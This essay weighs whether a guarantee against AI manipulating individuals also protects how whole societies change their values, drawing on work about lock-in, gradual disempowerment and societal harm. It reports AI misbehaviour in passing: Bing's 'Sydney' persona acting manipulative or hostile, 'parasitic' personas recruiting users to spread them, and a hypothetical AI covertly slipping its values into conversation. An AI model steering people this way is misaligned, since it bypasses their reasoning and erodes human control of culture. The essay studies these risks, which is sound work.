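# Protecting how societies change their values from AI steering, and whether protecting individual minds is enough

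## Minds, societies and the idea of a permanent guarantee

Some proposals for a world with very advanced AI include a permanent guarantee that no AI system will manipulate a human mind. This would protect individuals, but a society's values also change through collective processes, such as slow changes in customs, shifts in moral opinion, and elections. People disagree about whether a permanent guarantee should cover these processes too.

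An imagined case shows where the dispute starts. Several hundred million people ask the same three or four AI systems for advice: whether to take in an ageing parent, whether to report a colleague, whether to have a second child. Every answer is honest, gives the considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the person who asked. But the systems have similar habits. For example, they tend to mention the burden on the carer before the duty to the parent, and to describe the same four options. Twenty years later the society's values are different, though nobody can find a conversation in which an AI system wronged anyone. Perhaps people on average feel that they owe their parents less than they would otherwise have felt, or perhaps the average is unchanged but fewer people hold unusual views at either end.

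Influence that moves a population's values in a consistent direction is steering, whether or not anyone intends it. The case supposes that steering can happen through advice, and many people do ask AI for advice. By mid-2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and 49% of their messages asked for advice or information, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. In Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025), David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on OpenAI's study of the subject, describes the biggest use as "practical guidance", meaning personally tailored advice and instructions. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, counted more narrowly, including only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% of a sample of one million qualified, most of them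 about health, careers, relationships or money, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes behaviour. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who had AI advice rated it as more trustworthy and more convincing than the others rated human advice. Yet the AI group gave £25.80 on average, against £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences small enough to be due to chance. The result counts against a large effect from one conversation on one kind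 of choice. It is much weaker evidence against a small effect, because each average had a margin of error of about £4, so a shift of a pound or two would have been too small to detect.

Another of their findings fits the imagined case less well. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it advised people about their own money and suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the person it was talking to. So a leaning that is clear when a model answers alone may not carry over into its advice, and the imagined case requires some shared leaning to carry over.

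### What a guarantee for individuals would forbid

An individual guarantee is a lasting commitment that AI manipulation will not shape any person's beliefs or values. What it protects against depends on how manipulation is defined. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, gives a working definition of manipulation as the attempt to influence someone by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. It defines deception as the attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. The document permits evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but rules out bribes, techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and selective emphasis that leaves a false impression. It adds that it is a warning sign if the influencer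 would be uncomfortable disclosing the influence, or would expect the other person to be upset on learning of it.

By this standard, the advisers in the imagined case probably do nothing wrong, because mentioning the carer's costs first doesn't create a false belief or bypass anyone's reasoning. But the standard isn't clear-cut here, because some people might well be annoyed to learn that every adviser in the country put the costs first.

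Legal scholars have proposed rights that come close to a guarantee for individuals. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as an aid to human thinking, discusses two of them, "mental integrity" and "cognitive liberty", and describes the second as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. Both rights belong to individuals, so neither gives a society grounds for complaint when none of its members has been harmed.

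Anthropic's document separately addresses Claude's effect on society as a whole. Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and the company wants to avoid "a homogenization of views". But this guidance covers only one company's model, and the company can rewrite it. A societal guarantee would make this concern a lasting commitment to protect how a society changes its values, even where no individual has been wronged.

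### Why anyone would make it permanent

Legislatures can repeal ordinary laws. The case for a guarantee stronger than ordinary law rests on how long AI could make a set of values last. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, it would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human.

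The argument begins with how to store values. Written texts preserve them badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AGI that had studied a set of values in detail could answer such questions, and its builders could store it as digital data in many places. A few copies are enough to protect the data from small errors. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check, and a majority vote among the copies settles disagreements. The chance of getting that bit wrong falls to about 3 in 10,000 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five, provided the errors are independent.

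The next step is about motivation. Human officials have aims of their own and pass their posts to successors who think differently. AGI systems would avoid both problems if their designers could reliably give them the intended goals. Such systems might still change as they learned, so the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original and consult it whenever a hard question came up. The last step is about enemies. An institution with unrivalled military and economic power could watch for rebels and competitors, and could keep enough spare copies to survive almost any disaster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the steps about storage and enemies are solid and the one about motivation is less certain. They argue only that all this is feasible, and mostly leave open how likely it is.

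If they are right, a set of values, beliefs or institutions could in practice become dominant and very hard to reverse, a state called lock-in. The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that can secure its power for only ten years might use those years to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The possibility is a reason to want a permanent promise against manipulation, because one successful episode at the wrong moment might never be undone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention basic human rights as something people might want to reliably secure for a very long time, and note that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once.

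Permanence is dangerous because the machinery that would preserve a good rule would preserve a bad one equally well. MacAskill warns that even if a world committed itself only to some minimal moral norms, those norms could lead to a much wider lock-in. One remedy that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find plausible is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. But if voting and reflection are the only ways left to change a permanent order, anything that steers how people vote and reflect would also steer that order.

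### Culture, moral change and elections

Researchers define cultural evolution as change in socially learned ideas and practices, and divide it into three parts. Variation is the existence of different ideas and practices in a population. Transmission is how these pass from person to person, by watching or by teaching. Selection is how some become more common and others rarer because people adopt them at different rates. Ideas can also spread or die out by luck, as when the last few people who know a song happen to have no pupils. Evolutionary theorists call this drift, but "random drift" is clearer, because "drift" more often means any gradual movement of a population's average position.

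Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine culture* that AI now affects all three parts of cultural evolution, which are variation, transmission and selection. Their example of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied AlphaGo and also began to find moves unlike both its own and the old human ones.

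Chatbots mainly affect transmission. They pass on what people have written, including prejudices such as assumptions about the sex of nurses and doctors. They can help revive a dying language, but they can also erode a small one if its speakers let a model that handles it poorly correct their writing. Recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed shows, affect selection. When Twitter began to suggest whom to follow, the accounts that were already most popular gained disproportionately. People also exert selection on models. They rate a model's answers, companies train the next version on the ratings, and the models that please their users do better.

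The advisers in the imagined case take part in transmission by passing on moral considerations and in selection by affecting which ones a person meets first, and they can do both without saying anything false.

Moral change and elections both fit this scheme up to a point. New moral claims and new candidates supply the variation, conversation and campaigning spread them, and people take up some and drop others. But an election has a date, rules and a count. A losing party can identify the rule its opponents broke and ask for a recount, and everybody votes again a few years later. With moral change, nobody can name the day a country stopped thinking duels honourable, no rule governed how it decided, and there is no tally to inspect. The two are also connected, because even an accurate count reflects whatever values voters have come to hold by polling day.

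Some moral change happens without anyone changing their mind. Older people die and younger people with different views replace them, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list as one source of continually changing views in democracies. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on this turnover, and that people who could choose the next generation's values might lose that progress. An individual guarantee would need a definition of manipulation that covers people whose values are still forming, who have no earlier values of their own for comparison.

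### Three ways for a population to change

The society in the imagined case had either moved or narrowed, and a society can also split. These changes have different names. Drift, as above, is a gradual movement of the average. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of values, ideas or expression, whatever happens to the average. Polarization is a widening of the distance between opposed camps. Suppose six people say, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much grown children owe their parents:

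| | The six answers | Average | Number of different answers | Distance between the average of the lower three and that of the upper three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| After drift | 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| After homogenization | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| After polarization | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A survey that reported only averages would show the drift but not the other two changes. Those two changes can also occur together. For example, six people who answer 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 have narrowed to two opinions and moved far apart.

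It is not obvious in advance which of these AI is more likely to bring about. Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite futures. In one, a few very similar models dominate and cultural diversity shrinks. In the other, which they compare to the Tower of Babel, each person's model adapts to that person's outlook and confirms it, until people no longer share a picture of the world.

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that would not normally come about on its own. On that definition, a change in the average is not enough to show drift, because we also have to know where the average would have gone without the AI. The paper offers a framework and no new data, but it describes how drift could spread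 within a family. One member could grow very sure of some political claims after long conversations with a chatbot, and the others, some of whom may never have used one, could gradually come to expect less proof for such claims.

### Four positions

Some people think protecting each mind is enough, because values reached without manipulation are people's own, whatever the outcome. Others think society needs separate protection, because humans could gradually lose influence over culture and institutions even if no one is manipulated, which is known as gradual disempowerment. A third group opposes any permanent protection for culture because they expect it to lock in the values of whoever writes the rule. A fourth would guarantee only the conditions that let people keep changing their values, but they must explain how a permanent rule can preserve that openness.

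## The view that protecting each mind is enough

People who think an individual guarantee is enough argue that only the interests of persons ultimately count. A society has no experiences or hopes apart from those of its members, so nobody can harm it without harming some of them. If the people in the imagined case got honest answers, weighed them and made up their own minds, their new values are as fully their own as the old ones were, and nobody has grounds for complaint.

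The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar claim in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued against the idea that a government may impose burdens on one person for the sake of society as a whole. He wrote that there is "no social entity with a good" of its own that makes the sacrifice and then enjoys the benefit, only separate people, some of whom lose while others gain.

### Just steps from a just start

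Nozick also supplied a principle about change over time, though he applied it to property. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that people can justly come to own a thing in two ways. They can acquire something that nobody owned, or receive it through a voluntary transfer, such as a sale or gift, from someone entitled to it. If all holdings came about this way, the overall distribution is just, however unequal. As he puts it, "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares this to logic, where valid steps from true premises always lead to true conclusions.

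Applying the principle to values is an extension that Nozick did not make. It would go like this:

1. At some starting date, everyone holds their values legitimately.
2. Honest argument, teaching and example are permissible ways to change another person's values. Deception, threats and manipulation are not.
3. Someone who changes their values only under permissible influences holds the new ones as legitimately as the old.
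4. After the starting date all influence is permissible, because an individual guarantee is in force and works.
5. So at every later date everyone holds their values legitimately. A society's values are simply the values its members hold, so those are legitimate too.

The first step is the hardest to believe, because present values owe a good deal to conquest, propaganda and advertising, and nobody chose their first values as a child. Nozick faced the same difficulty with stolen property. He added a third principle, for rectifying past injustice, but left its content open and wrote that he knew of no thorough treatment of the subject. The problem is at least as bad for values. If a company tricks ten thousand people into an opinion and they honestly persuade ten million others, it is unclear whether the ten million hold the opinion legitimately, or how anyone could repair the damage.

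The principle also requires that a distribution actually came about fairly, not merely that it could have. A thief is still a thief even if his victims might have given him the money as a present. By the same reasoning, an AI company that had manipulated its users could not defend itself by showing that free debate might have led them to the same views.

Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example gives the individualist a further argument, against protecting a society's mix of values directly. Suppose wealth is distributed as your favourite theory recommends. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play basketball, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Those who paid did so willingly and the rest have what they had before, so Nozick sees no grounds for complaint. He concludes that no favoured pattern of holdings can last unless somebody continually interferes with people's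 choices.

Opinions behave the same way. Suppose a society has an ideal mix of views about what children owe their parents, and then a gifted writer persuades a million readers to take one side. To restore the mix, someone would have to silence the writer or persuade the readers to change back. A guardian who did this year after year to protect the society from steering would itself be steering the society's views.

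But the comparison with property fails in one respect. When a million people change their minds about ageing parents, everyone else keeps their own values but has to live by them under different laws and among neighbours with different expectations. Chamberlain's fans affect the people who stayed at home much less. An individualist will answer that nobody is entitled to neighbours who agree with them, which seems right but incomplete.

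Nozick's later work helps explain why someone might make a guarantee for individuals permanent and add no further protections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to think that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. A ban on manipulation fits that description because people can comply by leaving others' minds alone.

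### Whether a society can hold a right

A societal guarantee sounds like a right that belongs to a society, and some philosophers doubt that such rights exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that belongs to a group as a group, not to its members individually. In *Collective Rights?*, Jan Narveson (1991) is inclined to deny that there are any collective rights, on the ground that "only individuals can make decisions, can literally have values". He adds, though, that individualism leaves room for group rights in any reasonable sense of the term. The encyclopedia also discusses the sceptic Michael Hartney, who thinks that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, a premise he calls value-individualism, and that this rules out moral rights for groups altogether.

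Other doubts are more practical. Chandran Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, and other writers point out that cultural groups shift and overlap, so granting a right to a group may create the group it was meant to protect. When the same few AI systems advise people in a hundred countries, it is hard to say which society would hold a guarantee against AI steering. Kukathas and others also fear that a group's leaders will use its rights against its dissenters. If a society had a right to change in its own way, traditionalists could use that right to take legal action against a reformer who wrote pamphlets with the help of AI.

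Liberals who care about minority cultures often do not promise that those cultures will survive. According to the preface to *Multiculturalism* (1994), Jürgen Habermas would give members of minorities equal rights to associate freely and live without discrimination, but accepts that these rights do not guarantee any culture's survival. Patten, in *Cultural Success*, distinguishes a right to the success of one's culture from a right to fair treatment while pursuing that success, and finds the first implausible except in special conditions. By this reasoning, people who believe in a strong duty to parents could ask AI advisers to describe their view fairly, but could not demand that it still have followers in fifty years.

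Someone can accept the sceptics' premise that only individual lives have ultimate value and still think that people hold some rights jointly. On Joseph Raz's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a collective right exists when individuals share an interest in some public good, that shared interest is strong enough to put others under a duty, and no single member's interest would be strong enough alone. In the encyclopedia's example of a city with dangerous traffic, one pedestrian's interest in safety may not oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, but the combined interest of all the pedestrians may.

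One person's interest in living among people with varied moral opinions is probably too slight to impose a duty on an AI company, but the same interest shared by fifty million people might be enough. An individualist who rejects this has to argue that the shared interest is weak or that protecting it would restrict freedom too much, since pointing out that societies have no feelings doesn't answer the argument.

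### Trusting people about their own minds

The tradition of freedom of thought also supports this view. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, and so need room to change their minds. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects each person's freedom of thought. However, the covenant does not fit neatly with a purely individual view, because Article 1 gives all peoples a right of self-determination, which is a group right.

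Recent arguments about cognitive liberty offer grounds for objecting to the policing of a population's values. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, write about people who form close relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested that they had lost something important. Commentators treated the protests as symptoms of dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some products exploit their users, but argue that institutions should presume people competent to interpret their own experience. An institution that wants to override a person's account should have to show its grounds and remain open to correction.

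The same demand applies to values. If a woman reports that she thought hard about her father's care and changed her mind, an official who replies that AI steered her is claiming to know her mind better than she does. This objection is serious when the official's claim is about one person, but weaker when a claim is about averages. A researcher could find that AI advice had moved a country's opinion by three points without calling any citizen incompetent or knowing which citizens would otherwise have thought differently.

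### What makes a change of values legitimate

Protecting each mind requires some way to tell good influence from bad. Nora Ammann's series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) is about making sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, in individuals and society. She opens the series, in *1. Premise one*, by arguing that human values are malleable. Under the criterion in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a change is illegitimate if something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct the process and correct its course.

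The test concerns how a value changes, whatever the new value is. For example, a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz might go to concerts for several weeks, free to stop at any time, and come to love it. Someone else might come to love it inside a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first acquired it legitimately. A person whose video feed gradually fills with jazz falls somewhere in between, because nobody forced the taste on them but they did little to direct it.

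Ammann also applies the criterion to whole populations. A recommendation company may be able to make its users more predictable by changing what they want, and it profits when they are. Ammann counts this as illegitimate because the users take no active part in the change and the way the company orders what they see makes the change harder to correct. An AI assistant could do something similar by narrowing its owner's tastes until the owner always wants a burger and fries. Each user can complain individually about such steering, so a guarantee built on Ammann's criterion would already cover these cases.

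The imagined case is different, because every person in it could satisfy the criterion. A woman who decided at forty not to take in her father can seek other advice at fifty and come to regret her decision. But she has to notice a change in her values before she can correct it, and if her friends and colleagues all consulted the same advisers, their views will have shifted with hers, leaving her little to compare herself with. She can also correct only her own values. If she decides at fifty that her country has become cold towards the old, changing her own mind will do almost nothing to change the country.

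Her freedom may shrink later. Once few families live with their grandparents, builders stop designing houses for this arrangement and employers stop expecting it, so it becomes harder for her to act on a change of mind. An individualist could count that as a loss to her, but it comes after most of the change has happened, and no single conversation caused it. So everyone can meet Ammann's criterion while the population ends up in a state that many of its members would reject. Requiring that people also be able to correct their society's course together would avoid this, but the criterion would then test societies rather than individuals.

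### An AI that argues openly

Much writing about dangerous AI describes a system that hides its aims until it can seize power. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace (2024) considers a system with less reason to hide. It has unusual values and is more eloquent than most people, but it is not clever enough to take over the world, so it spreads its values as a human enthusiast would. In Grace's example, it wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag in that style for a cause likely to catch on, coin a slang word, or write essays and make videos. Grace reckons that taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, which for many systems would make modest persuasion a better option than a coup.

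An individual guarantee would rule out some of these tactics. Grace also mentions that an AI could subtly take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that elites share them. Implying this is deceptive if elites don't. An AI that slipped its values in unnoticed might well not want to disclose that it had, and Anthropic's document lists such reluctance as a warning sign. The harder case is an AI that announces what it wants, gives its reasons, answers every objection and wins over most of a country in ten years.

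The individualist view is that nobody in that country has been wronged. Human reformers have also started with odd opinions and won majorities, and a rule that protected a society from persuasion would have protected it from them too. Grace is undecided about how bad the outcome would be. People might lose everything they value well before any AI was close to seizing power. But if an AI only changed people's alphabets and emoji slightly to suit its own taste, people could still enjoy their conversations and both sides would gain. A reader replied to the post that the answer depends on how "grabby" the values are. An AI that is content with a fair number of stripes can live alongside people with other interests, but one that wants everybody to spend all their time making stripes cannot.

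An individualist can say that free people would never agree to spend their lives making stripes. That is a prediction about psychology, and Ammann sees little reason to expect human minds to withstand a superintelligent persuader. If Ammann is right, an AI could be entirely open about its aims and still bypass people's reasoning through skilled persuasion. The guarantee would then need a definition of manipulation that separates a good argument from one that people merely cannot resist. Anthropic's phrase about bypassing rational agency describes that difference but doesn't explain how to detect it. The individualist can instead accept the result and say that people who sincerely love making stripes have lost nothing by their own standards. This is consistent, but anyone who finds it hard to accept probably cares about something besides avoiding manipulation.

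### Steps that add up, and a wider guarantee

The main objection to the individualist view is that a long series of permissible steps can lead to a result that nobody chose. Small influences can compound across millions of people and may cause what the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls societal harm. Nozick would not have accepted that a result is bad just because nobody chose it. In the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he defends the state by arguing that it could grow out of anarchy without anyone intending it and without violating anyone's rights.

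Some unchosen results are harder to defend. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Will Kymlicka (1998) argues that a government can strip a national minority of power through settlement policy, language policy, or changes to the boundaries of the minority's province, while respecting every member's civil and political rights. For instance, if enough newcomers settle in the province, the original inhabitants can still vote but will always be outvoted. Kymlicka considers this an injustice. The parallel with AI advice is imperfect, because a government adopts a settlement policy and citizens can blame it, whereas the shared habits of several AI systems may not be anyone's policy. Still, his cases count against the idea that a group has no grounds for complaint as long as each member's standard rights are intact.

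The individualist's best reply is to widen the individual guarantee to cover cumulative exposure and the range of sources a person meets. An AI company would then have to answer for its system's total effect on a person over many years and could not defend each conversation separately. Everyone would also be able to consult advisers with different habits. Clean air is a model for this kind of guarantee because, although it is a public good, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Denise Réaume, that each person breathes it separately and it is reasonable to treat a polluter as violating each person's right to it.

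This reply covers much of the imagined case. Someone who had asked for advice a thousand times and heard about the burden on the carer first nearly every time would now have a complaint. So would someone whose assistant had narrowed their tastes to burgers and fries. The open persuader could still argue for its stripes, but it could not become the only voice people heard.

Both additions have drawbacks. Policing cumulative exposure would require someone to estimate how far AI had shifted a person's values. A researcher commenting on Ammann's post suggests comparing those values with the ones the person would have had without the system, but concedes that this might also block good changes that only the system would have brought about. The right to a range of sources would trouble a strict follower of Nozick, because somebody has to supply the sources, and a duty to supply things goes beyond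 leaving people alone.

Even the wider guarantee would not cover some influences. People who never use AI can take on new values from sincere relatives and neighbours who do, as in the family that Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe. A shift in values can also be too small to wrong any one person but large enough to decide a close vote.

A right to varied sources also cannot guarantee variety across a population. Suppose there are 500 competent AI advisers. In one country each person picks five at random, and in another everyone uses the same five. Both countries satisfy the right equally well, because everyone has five advisers. But if one of the five used in the second country has a serious moral blind spot, its advice reaches everyone there and only about one person in a hundred in the first.

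Unlike clean air, some goods exist only when people share them. Réaume's examples include friendship and team games, and she argues that any right to such a good must belong to a group. A lively public argument about what children owe their parents seems to be a good of this kind. It requires a country full of people who disagree and care enough to argue, which a company can't provide by giving each person five advisers.

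## The view that a society needs protection of its own

Some people think AI could take away a society's control over its own culture without wronging any of its members. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, even if no AI system plotted to seize power and every system did what its designers intended. If so, an individual guarantee would probably not prevent this loss, because it restricts only how AI systems treat each person.

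### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that recipes, customs, beliefs and values have always needed people to think them up, remember them and pass them on. Useful practices, such as a craft or a way of settling quarrels, often spread because the communities that used them did well. Harmful ones could also spread, by coercion or by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the damage was limited because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this limit a guardrail, and admit it was a poor one.

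*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) gives the example of Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa. In 1856 she had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today.

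A reader objected that the Xhosa still exist and number more than nine million. If most believers outlived the belief, they probably dropped it because they saw it fail, and people could keep learning from failures after AI begins to influence their values.

The argument's next step is that AI can replace people in every role they play in culture. Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and decide what to watch. AI systems already take part in making, spreading and selecting culture, and in time they could do all three without people. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome AI tutors and companions, because patience and affection are scarce and AI can supply both cheaply. Once much of public life runs through AI, avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage, much as going to court without a lawyer does now.

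Selection could then favor ideas that AI systems process and repeat easily, whether or not those ideas benefit people. Kulveit compares this to a virus that jumps species. A virus spreads poorly if it kills its main host too quickly, but nothing similar limits how deadly it is to an animal it infects only occasionally. If ideas came to spread mainly among AI systems, humans would be the occasional host.

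AI would also speed up cultural change, because it could generate and test far more versions of a slogan or a conspiracy theory than people can. This would be risky even if human taste still decided which versions succeeded. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and propaganda bots, and faster change would leave less time for that kind of learning.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new tools for their art and stronger ties with one another but little influence in the states around them. They grant that this isn't obviously bad in itself, though people would be much less able to steer their culture. In the worse outcome, people become a resource in cultural battles that they can hardly follow.

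This argument has a gap, because removing a limit on harm doesn't necessarily cause harm. Another reader of Kulveit's essay asked why ideas that don't need people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is ideas that persuade people to pour resources into spreading them through AI. His other examples include the belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors, and a culture that slowly restricts people's freedom to keep them safe. But a third reader suspected that the ideas that spread best among AI systems would be strange, with no particular power over humans. The evolutionary argument alone isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

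Kulveit also says none of this requires superhuman persuasion. He points to MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote about lock-in. MacAskill is not an irresistible speaker, but he helped build a set of ideas for which many people have given up money and careers. If AI systems produced equally attractive ideas, they could spread them as openly as the persuader in Grace's example, and an individual guarantee would not stop them.

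The guardrail may have been weaker than the argument requires. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the framework depends on how well societies served human interests to begin with. The economist Robin Hanson believes that competition between human cultures is already too weak to weed out harmful values. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that market competition among AI systems would restore strong selection. It might, but markets would favour whatever made AI systems profitable, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

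Competition between human groups might preserve some protection for societies. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) use a simulated population to compare people who use AI to complement their own work with people who use it as a substitute. They worry that reliance on AI could reduce variety and slow innovation, and present selection between groups as a safeguard. This safeguard depends on differences between groups, so it would do little if every country took its advice from the same three or four AI systems.

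### What happened with Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that AI helped to spread. In early 2023, people using Microsoft's Bing Chat came across a character that called itself Sydney and was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Llama 3.1.

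This proves very little. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harms were small. People did most of the spreading, presumably because they found the conversations funny and alarming, so human taste still determined what spread. A model's ability to play Sydney on request doesn't show that the character has escaped human control, since a model can play Hamlet too. The story also includes no evidence that anyone's values changed.

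One link in the chain, that what people write about AI affects later models, has better support. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. On questions that matched the added text, extra documents about AI behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut it to 9%. The larger effect of the good examples suggests that people can use this loop deliberately. The experiment measured only the models' behaviour.

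In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) described a later case that involves users more directly, in which chatbot personas fixated on spirals got their users to "awaken" more personas like them. Lopez thought most of these relationships were parasitic, though many were fairly benign and psychosis was the exception.

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, used the comparison with parasites to make predictions in *Persona Parasitology* (2026). A persona that depends on a long relationship should do its user only limited harm, because it persists only if the user keeps coming back. One that spreads through training data depends on the user only to post some text, so it could be much more harmful. Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, and wrote that if the personas still looked alike in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. He also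 noted that an important difference from biology is that people control how companies train the models. The work is valuable because its predictions could be proved wrong, which is hard to say of the Sydney example.

### Harm beyond the people directly affected

Even if the evolutionary argument is right, a court or regulator can't learn from it what wrong to look for. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, supplies some legal concepts by distinguishing individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose a police force uses biased face-recognition software. A black man it wrongly identifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone the software treats unfairly because of their skin colour. Societal harm extends to people the software never scans, because they too have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

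Smuha argues that societal harm doesn't reduce to the others because it damages a different interest. Someone who never goes to court still has an interest in honest courts. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from repeated actions by many organisations, so no single one of them caused it. An individualist could reply that an interest everybody has is still an interest of individuals, and on Raz's account of shared interests that seems right. But the reply doesn't refute her practical point that adding up the complaints of the people directly affected would miss most of the damage.

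Those people often don't complain anyway, and Smuha names three reasons. They may not know what happened (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice because they gained from it, without considering its effect on others (the egocentrism problem). A woman who asks an AI adviser whether to take in her father could face all three. She can't see the pattern across millions of answers, the answer she got did her little or no harm, and she was glad to have it.

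The imagined case fits Smuha's definition of harm less well. Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and in each of her main examples somebody also wrongs an individual, through discrimination, manipulation or an unjust official decision, but nobody does so in the imagined case. To call the result a societal harm, one has to say who acted wrongly. The best candidate is probably a company that could have checked whether its system was moving opinion across a population and chose not to.

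Smuha turns to European environmental law for remedies. Pollution can also build up slowly and do little harm to any one person, and the law requires public oversight even if no victim sues. Before approving a large project, the authorities must have an assessment of its effects and let the public comment. Smuha proposes that a public body should likewise publish an assessment of an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying the system, and that independent auditors should check the system later.

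Environmental law also provides for public monitoring. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about the state of the environment, and a similar agency could track AI's effects on society. Finally, the Aarhus Convention gives people procedural rights to request environmental information, comment on decisions, and go to court if the authorities ignore these rights or break environmental law. They can use these rights without showing personal harm. Smuha would create equivalent rights for AI in public services, and suggests exploring them for private systems that have become part of the public sphere. AI advisers with hundreds of millions of users would be obvious candidates.

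Smuha concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Changes in values are also harder to judge, because almost everyone wants less oil in the sea but people disagree about whether a weaker sense of duty to parents counts as damage at all. Her procedural rights work fairly well here, since a right to information or to comment doesn't require an official view about which values are correct. An agency with the power to correct a nation's values would need such a view. Kulveit and colleagues, who want people to keep their influence over culture, warn against giving states that role because it would give them unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world.

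### A loss that nobody notices

Rights to complain and comment are useful only if someone can tell that something is wrong. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people may be unable to tell when something is wrong with their culture. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems gradually displace the ways human communities produce, select, pass on and argue about their culture. The culture then stops mainly serving human flourishing or responding to what people want, and people can no longer recognise what has happened.

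Sahoo thinks the most serious displacement of people by AI happens in conversation. People develop their values partly by talking and arguing with friends, teachers and rivals. If AI companions, therapists and debating partners take over those roles, human experience has less effect on how the culture changes.

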